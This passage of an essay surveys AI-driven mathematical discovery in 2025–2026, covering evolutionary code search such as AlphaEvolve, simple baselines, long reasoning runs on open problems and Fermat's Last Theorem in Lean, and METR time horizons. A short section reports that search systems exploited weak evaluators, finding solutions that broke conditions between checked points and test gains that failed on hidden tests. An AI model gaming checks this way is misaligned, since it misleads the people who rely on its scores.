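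In Google DeepMind's announcement, *FunSearch*, Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) call this the largest increase in 20 years and the first discovery by a language model on a challenging open problem. The announcement came 16 months before Patel wrote that he knew of no discovery by a language model. He may not have known of this one, or he may have credited the search around the model. Part of the progress also came from the researchers, who noticed symmetries in some high-scoring programs, used them to restate the problem, and got better results from the next runs.

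FunSearch evolved 10 to 20 lines of code and needed millions of samples from a fairly small model. Its 2025 successor, AlphaEvolve, evolves whole files of code with stronger models and needs only thousands of samples. Its best-known result is a method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for two-by-two matrices that takes seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it recursively to four-by-four matrices takes 7² = 49. AlphaEvolve's method can also be applied recursively to larger matrices.

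AlphaEvolve's database held programs that search for multiplication methods by adjusting numbers until they describe a correct one. Over 15 changes, the starting program gained random noise to stop it settling too early, a penalty on numbers not close to whole or half values, and a schedule for varying that penalty. Specialists would recognise most of these techniques, but finding a combination that worked took a chain of changes, each building on the last.

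On many other problems, AlphaEvolve also stores the best mathematical object found so far. Each new program gets that object and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Programs that make large, rough gains tend to do best early, and those that make fine adjustments tend to do best later. Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Inside Google, it found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources, and it cut the training time of the Gemini models by 1%.

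### Sixty-seven problems and what the users knew

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and a colleague (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported both successes and failures. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. Preparing a problem usually took no more than a few hours. On one fairly easy problem, the cheapest way to beat the published record was to run a cheap model many times, for a few dollars. On a harder one, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

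The harder problem was to find small Nikodym sets. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid is on a line whose other points all belong to the set. In a two-dimensional grid of q² points, AlphaEvolve at first left out only about q log q of them. Mathematicians already knew, for certain values of q, how to leave out about q^(3/2), which is far more when q is large. Georgiev and colleagues then told AlphaEvolve that a construction of that size existed, without saying how it worked. It immediately found constructions of roughly that size, and eventually several that matched the known result.

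The results of the two experiments differed because of one sentence from people who knew the field; the database was the same in both. Georgiev and colleagues say that experts in a problem's subject always got much better results than other users. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve's Nikodym sets were too complicated for Gemini Deep Think, Google's reasoning system, to analyse easily. The mathematicians simplified the idea by hand and found a better construction, and Tao wrote a separate paper about it.

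A related problem on Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, needed less human help. AlphaEvolve wrote a program that built small sets for a family of grid sizes, Deep Think proved a formula for the sets' size, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. But in four and five dimensions, people had to check the proofs.

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at constructions "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had spent the time to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new insight.

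### The systems of 2026

Tamulevičius, an engineer at Google, announced that the company now sells AlphaEvolve to any customer of its cloud service. There are also free alternatives, such as *CodeEvolve* (2025), which reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

Several newer designs give the model more continuity between scored submissions. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) keeps the islands and archive, but an agent keeps working on a candidate and runs its own experiments before submitting it for a formal score. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (2026) describes CORAL, which runs several agents side by side. The agents share their best solutions, and the system prompts them to change strategy after repeated failures.

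*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records on a public list of circle packings for $28. Its system is one short script that keeps only the best program so far, rather than a database or islands of programs, and asks a model to improve it. If a system this simple can set records, elaborate populations may contribute less than their designers think.

### Whether the population matters

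Novikov and colleagues tested this by always showing the model the original starting program instead of programs from the database. With the same computing budget, AlphaEvolve then did clearly worse on matrix multiplication and on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. Results also got worse when it used only a small model or when the prompt left out background information. Building on earlier programs therefore helped on both problems, but the comparison was weak because the alternative kept returning the model to a crude first draft.

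Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, chose two stronger alternatives. Parallel sampling has a model write many programs from scratch and keeps the best one. In sequential sampling, the model writes a batch of programs, sees a random handful of those that ran without errors, and writes another batch. This passes earlier work forward but never favours programs with high scores. They compared both methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, and spent $20 per method on each of nine problems. The table includes AlphaEvolve's results for reference, though its budget was probably much larger.

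| Problem | Better | Parallel sampling | Sequential sampling | ShinkaEvolve | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.522 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8955 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3810 | 0.3809 |
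| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1095 | 1.1584 |
| Ratio of longest to shortest distance | Lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | Higher | 438 | 438 | 402 | 593 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 | 2.63586 |

Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems, and parallel sampling did so on four. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so another run could easily have reversed the close results. The only large gap is on the kissing number problem, where AlphaEvolve's 593 beat the previous record by one and none of the $20 methods got past 438. This is also one of the problems on which AlphaEvolve did worse without its database, so accumulated work probably matters there, but ShinkaEvolve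 had a database too and came last.

Parallel sampling matched or beat AIDE, a specialised evolutionary system, in two of ten machine learning contests with 24 hours per task. Sequential sampling did so in six. Passing earlier programs forward therefore seems to help on some tasks, even when the programs are not carefully selected.

Gideoni and colleagues found that the way people set up a problem often mattered more than the search method. All the methods improved the old record for the uncertainty inequality from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then restated the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482 for the same $20. The systems could not make this change themselves, and it improved the result by nearly 20 times as much as the first search had.

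Later comparisons mostly agree. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) analyses records of earlier runs and finds that independent samples can often match evolution with a fraction of the tokens. This is plausible because an evolutionary prompt has to include whole programs, so each attempt uses more tokens. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that a simple method that keeps the model fixed and changes only the program beats repeated sampling, evolution and training, and it calls added training "an unnecessary complication". However, TTT-Discover had found that training clearly helped on one chip problem, so which method works best may depend on the problem and on how well researchers tune each method.

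*Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) compared its model-guided search for codes that protect quantum computers from errors with a plain genetic algorithm, which varies candidates mechanically. The genetic algorithm beat the model-guided search by 47% on the amount of information the codes could hold, and used 14,000 evaluations rather than 213,000. But in the cases where the model-guided search had found nothing, the algorithm's codes scored at most 4 on a combined measure of quality, while the model-guided search's best codes elsewhere scored 8 or more. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the genetic algorithm, because it received no feedback on how well its codes corrected errors.

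### What accumulates

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 121 runs of 100 attempts each, from four systems and five models. The typical winning program was only six steps from the starting program in mathematics and four in programming contests. Most attempts were on branches that contributed nothing to the winner.

The searches also repeated themselves. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier from the same family of programs, typically five attempts before. This share grew during nearly every run. A parent program doesn't include the code deleted from its ancestors, so a model that sees only the parent can easily propose that code again. GEPA, one of the four systems, had the same problem even though it writes lessons in ordinary language to guide later changes.

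Much of the late progress came from adjusting numerical constants. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and used a standard tuning method to try 24 settings of their constants. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the entire run. Structural changes were more likely to raise the score than most other changes, but the models made them less often than small adjustments.

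All this looks more like efficient search than sustained inquiry. A researcher who spends a year on a problem should get better at choosing what to try next, but a frozen model has only the programs in its prompt to guide its choice. The best evidence against this view is AlphaEvolve's 15 changes, each of which built on the earlier ones. Pelleriti's runs were also short and used cheaper models, so the lines of descent could be longer with stronger models and thousands of attempts.

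Selecting programs by score limits which ideas the database can pass on. In the cap set example, the program with half the idea scored as well as the starting program, so it had a fair chance of surviving. If it had scored 6, the system might never have chosen it again. Wiles returned to a failed method because he understood what was good about it, but a low score doesn't show what is good about a program.

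The people who use these systems do learn from one run to the next. Georgiev and colleagues say they got better at writing prompts with practice. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Some of the long work on a problem had shifted from finding an answer to describing a good one.

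### Where there is no score

Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic evaluator. This requirement rules out most laboratory science, where someone has to run the experiment by hand. A language model can grade qualities such as simplicity, but they did not design AlphaEvolve to depend on such grades.

Even in mathematics, the search needs a score that reflects small improvements. One of the 67 problems asks for cylinders that all touch one another. Counting the pairs that touch would give the search little guidance, because a near miss counts the same as a wide gap. Scoring the distances between cylinders worked better and faster. For many problems, the method is also suited only to finding examples, not to proving that no better one exists. A program can produce an arrangement of 593 spheres, which proves that at least 593 fit, but no arrangement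 can prove that 594 don't.

Weak evaluators can also let flawed solutions score well. When an evaluator checked a condition only at selected points, AlphaEvolve sometimes found solutions that violated the condition between those points. For two of the four systems that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, gains on public tests did not carry over to hidden tests on at least 30% of the programming contest problems.

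A new field is further out of reach, since nobody could have written an evaluator for the worth of Galois's first ideas.

### The public records in August 2026

Most of the seven algorithm records in which METR found no clear acceleration should suit evolutionary search, because a computer can measure progress on them. METR's August 2026 survey, *How much has discovery accelerated?*, gives the figures:

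| Record | What it measures | Progress by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT | Time to train a small language model | About 700 times faster since 2019; five AI contributions, a fairly small share of the total |
| CIFAR-10 | Time to train an image classifier | An AI system cut the 2.59-second record by about 23% |
| Hutter Prize | Compression of a fixed Wikipedia file | No new record since October 2023 |
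| Gurobi | Speed of a commercial optimisation program | Gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in the releases of 2022 to 2025 |
| MIPLIB | Best solutions to a public set of optimisation problems | Largest waves in late 2019 and early 2020 |
| Stockfish | Strength of a chess engine | About 50 rating points a year, none credited to AI |
| Matrix multiplication exponent | Cost of multiplying very large matrices | 2.371339 since 2024, all from human proofs |

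The last row shows that a real discovery need not break a record. If a method multiplies four-by-four matrices in 48 steps, applying it repeatedly to larger matrices gives an exponent of log₄ 48, or about 2.79. That improves on Strassen's 2.81 but is still well above the record of 2.37, which mathematicians reached using quite different theory.

Besides unequal spending and secrecy, METR offers two possible explanations. Algorithms may be harder for language models, either by nature or because developers train the models less on them. Or the data may be too poor to reveal a change.

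Secrecy is plausible for AI training, since companies gain directly from faster training and have announced some internal improvements without releasing the details. It explains less about chess engines. The baseline experiments suggest that many of these records may also be about as good as the usual way of stating the problem allows. If so, more search would add little until someone restated the problem.

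AI has produced more results of this general kind since August. The circle-packing records date from September, and in November *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) described how teams of agents had improved quantum algorithms for modelling chemistry and fusion energy. Neither result belongs to METR's seven series, so they don't overturn its finding, but they make it a less reliable guide to algorithms in general. Some of the series are also slow to show changes. Gurobi publishes its comparison once a year, so a large gain made during 2026 would not have appeared by August.

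## Hours and days of continuous reasoning

Most evolutionary searches discard the model's reasoning after each program it writes. In a long run of continuous reasoning, the model can use what it learned in the first hour to decide what to try in the tenth. Enough hours of this might substitute for a researcher's years of work, but comparing the two requires a common unit.

### Tokens and working years

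Suppose a person thinks in words at 150 a minute, about the speed of speech, for eight hours a day and 250 days a year. That makes

150 × 60 × 8 × 250 = 18 million words

or some 24 million tokens, at four tokens to every three words. On this scale, a full context window of a million tokens is about ten working days, 31 million tokens is a little over one working year, and Wiles's seven years are 168 million tokens.

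The scale is very rough, because a token is not a fixed amount of thought. Mathematicians think partly in pictures and hunches that they never put into words, while models write out a lot that a person would skip. In one passage of Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, Claude needs the class number of a certain algebra, a small whole number that a specialist could look up. Claude wrote several hundred words, changing its answer from 2 to 1 and back to 2. But some tokens express more than a word of human thought does. Elsewhere in the record, Claude recalls a proposition from a 1990 paper in one line that a student might need months to understand.

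On this scale, every month of a researcher's year also counts the same. But if Byrnes is right, by December she is thinking with concepts she didn't have in January, whereas a frozen model's weights don't change while it works.

Most runs of several days don't fit in one context window. At 50 tokens a second, a single copy of a model fills a million-token window in about five and a half hours. To continue, it has to summarise its work, save it to files or hand it to another copy, so a long run usually depends on written memory as well as the context window.

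### Three hours on an open problem

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts fall into 372 families, each with a main result and sometimes consequences or alternative proofs. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the "equivalent compute of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking". Pro is a paid version of ChatGPT that spends extra computation on hard questions. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent.

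*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that three Pro hours use very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, or between ten working days and ten months on the scale above. For comparison, Epoch AI has used a limit of a million tokens per question on FrontierMath, its test of hard mathematics. Twenty million tokens in three hours would be about 1,850 a second, much faster than one copy of a large model normally writes. If the true figure is near 20 million, the "three hours" probably include several lines of reasoning run in parallel.

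OpenAI describes 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. By October 10, Leech and colleagues had counted complete Lean certificates for 42%. They also counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 that had needed repairs, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level.

Some people had spent much of their lives on these problems. The release contains a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, finding even slightly better approximate answers than a standard method gives is intractable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduces, Jake Boggan says he spent thousands of hours over 24 years on Barnette's conjecture, a problem about networks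 that was also in the release.

At 150 words a minute, 3,000 hours of thinking is 36 million tokens, so Boggan may well have used more tokens on his problem than the model did. The number of years people have worked on a problem is therefore a poor guide to how much reasoning it needs. The model also started with far more of the literature in its weights than either of them could have read.

Moshkovitz's first impressions of the Unique Games proof bear on whether a short run can produce new concepts. She found the paper almost impossible to read without help from AI, and said the proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code" with a strange recursive construction. She wrote this in text messages on the first evening, and thought a proof with a more natural code might exist. If she is right about the construction, the model did more than combine standard tools.

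A few results took longer. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists two exceptions to the fixed procedure behind most of the release, a case of the Hodge conjecture and a result on the Riemann zeta function. The model proved in 199 pages that the zeta function has no zeros in the outer quarter of the critical strip, an eighth on each side. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a sliver that narrows with height. Leech and colleagues assume this proof took far more than three hours. They quote the mathematician Calegari, who said nobody had imagined such a strong intermediate result without a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. In the spring, Tao had called AI tools really bad at partial progress, but this result is a very large piece of partial progress.

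The results also build on one another. Four other papers in the release cite the zeta result. The proof that no algorithm can decide whether an equation has a solution in fractions is 62 pages long and relies on two other new theorems from the release. Unless one run produced all three, a person or program carried theorems from one run to another. The three-hour average leaves out the earlier work that a result relies on.

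### Three days on one conjecture

In November 2026 a research system at the company Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Take a polynomial p of degree d in n variables, each of which is 0 or 1, and suppose that p always lies between 0 and 1. The influence of a variable measures how much p changes, on average, when that variable flips. The conjecture says that if p has a fixed amount of variance, then some variable has influence at least

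1 / poly(d)

where poly(d) is a polynomial in d that doesn't depend on n. The average of all n variables shows why the condition on variance is necessary. Its degree is 1, and flipping one variable changes it by only 1/n, so no variable matters much. But its variance is 1/(4n), which also shrinks towards zero, so it isn't a counterexample.

The conjecture matters because the probability that a quantum algorithm answers yes after a few queries to its input is a polynomial of low degree. If such a polynomial always has an influential variable, an ordinary computer can look up that variable, then find the next influential one, and soon predict the answer for most inputs. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the theorem rules out superpolynomial quantum speedups for yes-or-no questions about random inputs. He and Andris Ambainis posed the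 conjecture in 2009, and a proof he wrote about in 2019 turned out to be wrong.

The system ran several copies of a non-public Anthropic model, according to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026) reports that the system studied existing results, proposed approaches and checked intermediate steps. It had a complete proof on the third day and then improved the proof twice. Every version passed verification in Lean.

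This result is stronger evidence that a long run can replace years of work than most of the October results are, because the system worked on one problem for days without a proof to follow. It did have earlier partial results, since four researchers had already proved a special case. They are now preparing a shorter account of the full proof. One success is also weak evidence of how often a three-day run works.

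### Eleven days on a known proof

The longest of these runs had a different goal, which was to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. A small team at Anthropic started Claude on it on August 7, 2026. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem, and after that they only commented on priorities or offered encouragement. Many copies of Claude worked in parallel and finished the proof in eleven days, averaging almost two theorems a minute. The proof used 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code.

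The agents worked on a platform called Prove2Me, which divides a proof into "cards". Each card holds one statement and, later, its proof, and the platform records which cards depend on which. Before an agent tried to prove a card, other agents usually checked that its statement was true. The agent could then prove the card using only the statements of the cards it depended on. So the shared graph of cards, rather than any agent's context, held the state of the project.

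The agents finished some steps much sooner than they had expected. On the morning of day 5, they allowed one to three weeks for the rest of an argument by the mathematician Barry Mazur, and they finished it at about 9:40 that evening. On day 10, an agent took two hours and 16 minutes to complete a step that another had expected to take weeks. It explained that one of its earlier proofs "already contained the hard representation theory in disguise". This is a small example of old work becoming useful for something new, as Wiles's abandoned method did. The agents finished the last two major parts within a minute of each other on the evening of day 11, which completed the proof of the theorem.

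But the agents were formalising a proof that already existed. They followed the argument of Wiles and Taylor as three mathematicians had set it out in the 1990s, and adapted 106 files from earlier Lean projects. They knew that the theorem was true, how to prove it and which major results they needed. Wiles had to find most of that out. The agents did have to find substitutes for individual steps where the textbook method was awkward in Lean. On day 5, for example, Claude got stuck classifying certain objects on two curves glued together at several points, and replaced the geometric method with an algebraic one.

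Eleven days is still remarkable compared with the human project at Imperial College London, which is funded from 2024 to 2029 and plans to assume some results from the 1980s for now. That project has a different aim, which is to build a library that people can read, maintain and reuse. Asked later to compare the two, Claude said that its files were not readable as mathematics and proved the major theorems only in restricted forms. Mathematicians who studied Wiles's proof learned methods they could extend, but they can learn much less from Claude's.

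### How long runs go wrong

Work was also lost in the Fermat run because agents proved each card in isolation and often proved the same thing again. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files match one in another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. When a proof only has to be correct, this repetition mainly wastes computation. In research, an agent that doesn't know what another has learned may also repeat the other's mistakes.

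Something like that happened on the last day, when Claude cancelled a multiplication on the wrong side of an equation at 5:51 pm, then noticed and corrected it. This was a more abstract version of concluding that a = b from a² = b², which is wrong because 3 and −3 have the same square. At 8:25 pm, after another agent objected, Claude found the same kind of error in its review of a lemma it had approved. The lemma was false as written. That morning, a reviewer had also passed a false lemma by arguing through a case that a second reviewer actually computed.

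These errors did no lasting harm because other agents and Lean caught them. Rare errors add up over a long run, as in the cup-tracking tests. If each of 29,511 unchecked theorems had a 99.99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be only about 5%. A reliable checker lets agents retry a failed step before later work builds on the error. The longer a run goes without one, the more likely it is that later work rests on an error. A long run in laboratory science or philosophy is therefore much riskier than one in Lean.

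A long run can also drift from its goal. On day 4, Claude looked at a lemma that another agent had estimated at a few days' work. The lemma was stated for a large class of curves, and in that form it depended on a theorem by Ribet that the project had estimated at months. The proof needed the lemma for only one kind of curve, which had a shortcut. A solitary agent might have spent a long time on the general version. Runs can also get stuck in loops, as the evolutionary searches did when they kept restoring deleted code.

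More thinking can make an answer worse. Claude's first guess at the class number was correct, but it then argued itself into the wrong number before recovering. On day 3 it nearly withdrew a true claim before finding an example that settled the matter. In either case, Claude would have ended with a mistake if it had run out of tokens at the wrong moment. Yen and colleagues found a similar effect on long inputs. Claude chose most of the excerpts from the Fermat run, so they may include more recoveries than were typical.

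### How long a task models can finish

METR tries to measure endurance more systematically. It gives models tasks that people have also done, or whose human completion time it has estimated, and fits a curve like

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. The model itself may finish much faster or slower.

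GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, but only 25 minutes for 80% success, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. By then, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, thought her prediction had been much too conservative.

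METR added much longer tasks for its November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Citing figures from The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

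A working year is 50 such weeks, or between five and six doublings. At the current rate, models would reach a year in about 20 months and Wiles's seven years in about two and a half years, though I would not rely on these estimates.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI does not rise steadily with the time a task takes humans. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above 30 minutes, the relation is closer to the one METR assumes, which gives the trend some support. But a year-long problem also differs from 50 week-long problems, because the last week's work may depend on what the person learned in all the earlier weeks.

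The horizon is also shorter where a computer can't score the result. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee. Yet models have proved conjectures that experts had failed to prove for decades. The time a task takes people is a reasonable measure of its difficulty for models in ordinary software work, but a poor one for open problems and matters of judgement.

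### The problems that stayed unsolved

OpenAI's model produced publishable results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%, and full solutions to about 6%. These rates depend heavily on the list of problems. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with the 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The Mastodon account theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get the ten results of August, which would be a rate of 2%. Because rates vary with the list, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* proposes a fixed set of open problems as a stable denominator.

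Whether more time would have solved the remaining problems depends, as with repeated attempts, on whether the model was unlucky or lacked an idea they needed. OpenAI's average can't distinguish these cases because it covers only the results, and the failures may have used more computation or less. It would help to know when the successes came. If many came just before the model stopped, a longer run would probably have found more.

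Leech and colleagues report apparent proofs for 90 (18%) of the 500 open problems that AI models rank as most important, twice the rate for the whole list. If reasoning length were the main limit, one would expect a lower rate for these problems, since people had presumably spent the most years on them. But OpenAI may have given some of them extra computation, as it did for the zeta function, and famous problems also have more partial results to build on.

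Matrix multiplication shows how hard it is to separate time from other causes. OpenAI's October release lowered the upper bound on ω, the matrix multiplication exponent, from about 2.37 to 9/4. On November 24, OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he had expected proving ω > 2 to be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. He had often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that ω was 2.

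A question that the October release left half answered took only seven more weeks to settle. The later work may have used a longer run or a better model, and the October result also gave it an exact number to aim for. To find out how much time alone contributes, OpenAI could give the same model ten times as long on the problems it failed to solve, once with the October theorems in its context and once without.

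## Many parallel attempts against depth on one line of work

OpenAI could also use that tenfold increase to make ten separate attempts at each problem. These can run in parallel, so ten take no longer than one, but each starts from the original problem. They can replace one long line of work only if a single attempt can reach the solution, or if later attempts can start from what earlier ones found.

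### Starting afresh and saving each step

For k independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is again 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Now suppose a solution needs m steps in a row, and a model finds each step with probability q once it has the earlier ones. An attempt from scratch has to get every step right, which happens with probability qᵐ, so the model needs about 1/qᵐ attempts. If it can save each correct step and continue from there, a step takes about 1/q tries and the whole solution about m/q. For q = 0.01 and m = 5:

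Starting afresh: 1/0.01⁵ = 10,000,000,000 attempts

Saving each step: 5/0.01 = 500 tries

Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, prove a simple case of this. A generator writes 0 or 1 at random, and the task is to get a string of D zeros. Writing whole strings until one is right takes D · 2ᴰ digits on average, while checking each digit as it appears and redrawing the wrong ones takes 2D. For a string of 20 zeros, the first method takes about 21 million digits and the second takes 40.

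The saving depends on recognising a correct step when it turns up. Botta and colleagues assume a perfect checker, which can tell whether the text so far can still lead to a solution. Lean can't do that. It can confirm that a lemma is true, but most true lemmas are no use for the problem at hand. A checker that sometimes approves bad steps is still worth having, though its errors multiply. If it approves a fraction f of them, the chance that an approved step is right is

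q / (q + (1 − q) · f)

Suppose the model keeps every approved step, can reliably test the finished solution, and starts again if the test fails. For the same five steps, it then needs this many tries:

| Bad steps that the checker approves | Average number of steps tried |
|---|---|
| None | 500 |
| 1 in 100 | About 7,800 |
| 1 in 10 | About 7 million |
| All | 50 billion |

The last row is the ten billion fresh attempts, with five steps each.

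Starting again from the beginning is wasteful when only the latest step was bad. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analyses a method that sometimes goes back a step instead. In one example, the checker's ratings arrive one step late, so they can't help choose the next step but do show whether the last one was a mistake. The paper proves that, for a broad class of checker errors, going back prevents the errors from building up as the text gets longer.

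Many agents can share the 500 tries. If 500 agents work on step one at once, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them finds it. The others then need to hear about it before they can work on step two. So the solution takes five rounds, and adding more agents won't reduce that to four unless one of them finds two steps in one round.

### What repeated sampling gains

The best-known early study of repeated attempts, *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Gemma-2B, a very small model, solved 0.02% of a set of programming contest problems with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000. But the eight Pythia models, which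 are weaker still, solved none of those problems with the same number of attempts.

The formula for independent attempts predicts much larger gains if one uses the average success rate for p. With a 15.9% chance on every bug, 30 attempts would have solved 99% of them. The average was hiding a mixture of easy bugs and very hard ones. When p varies between problems, the correct expression for coverage is

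1 − E[(1 − p)ᵏ]

where E is the average over problems. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, show that this can never exceed the result from using the average p. They and *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) also derive how coverage grows when a set contains many problems with a very small p. The share of problems still unsolved then falls roughly as

k^(−α)

where α is smaller when more of the problems are very hard. If α is 0.3, halving the unsolved share takes ten times as many attempts, and halving it again takes another ten times as many. Any problems with p = 0 stay unsolved at any budget. This resembles Cunningham and Shetty's apple tree, except that between the low and the high apples there are many that an agent can reach only with a great deal of luck.

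A correct answer among many attempts also has to be identified. Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts by a small Llama model from 100 to 10,000 per problem on MATH, a collection of competition problems. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. When they chose the final answer by majority vote or with a learned scoring model, the largest improvement in accuracy was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

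Bay and Yearick explain that voting stalls because, as attempts accumulate, the vote settles on the model's most common answer. If that answer is wrong, further attempts only increase its lead. In one set of records, a model with a billion weights answered 500 problems 256 times each. It produced the right answer at least once for 88% of the problems, but its most common answer was right for only 45%. For mathematics in Lean, a proof checker removes this gap by identifying correct proofs, but a laboratory scientist with 256 hypotheses would still have to test them.

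### How alike the attempts are

The same records show that attempts can be independent and still produce few different answers. Once a problem's difficulty was known, the success of one attempt gave almost no information about the next. Yet 256 attempts at a problem typically produced only about 13 different answers. Throws of a die are also independent, but they can give only six different numbers.

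Two attempts can also reach the same answer by different methods, which matters more for research. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted strategies on 80 competition problems. One problem asks how many towers of eight cubes a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes. A solver can add up three cases, one for each colour of leftover cube. Or the solver can notice that putting the leftover cube on top of each tower gives a different arrangement of all nine cubes, and count those arrangements in one calculation to get the answer, 1,260.

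Four leading models of early 2026 each solved at least 95% of the problems. When Yang and colleagues asked for several strategies, the models found between 110 (Claude Opus 4.6) and 184 (Gemini 3.1 Pro), compared with 217 in solutions that people posted online. Repeating the request had diminishing returns. On 20 of the problems, the strongest model found only 39 of the 55 human strategies after three runs. The human list pools the work of many people, which makes it a fair comparison for parallel search, where the alternative to a thousand copies of one model is a community of different people. The comparison doesn't show that a model is less inventive than one person. The models also found 50 valid strategies missing from the human list.

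Researchers disagree about how narrow models are in open-ended work. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that when 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the answers formed just two clusters, with time as a river or a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but so did dozens of rarer comparisons across the full set, such as a glacier or a calligrapher. Much of that variety came from five models that offered several metaphors at once. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased diversity, and noted that nobody had collected human answers for comparison.

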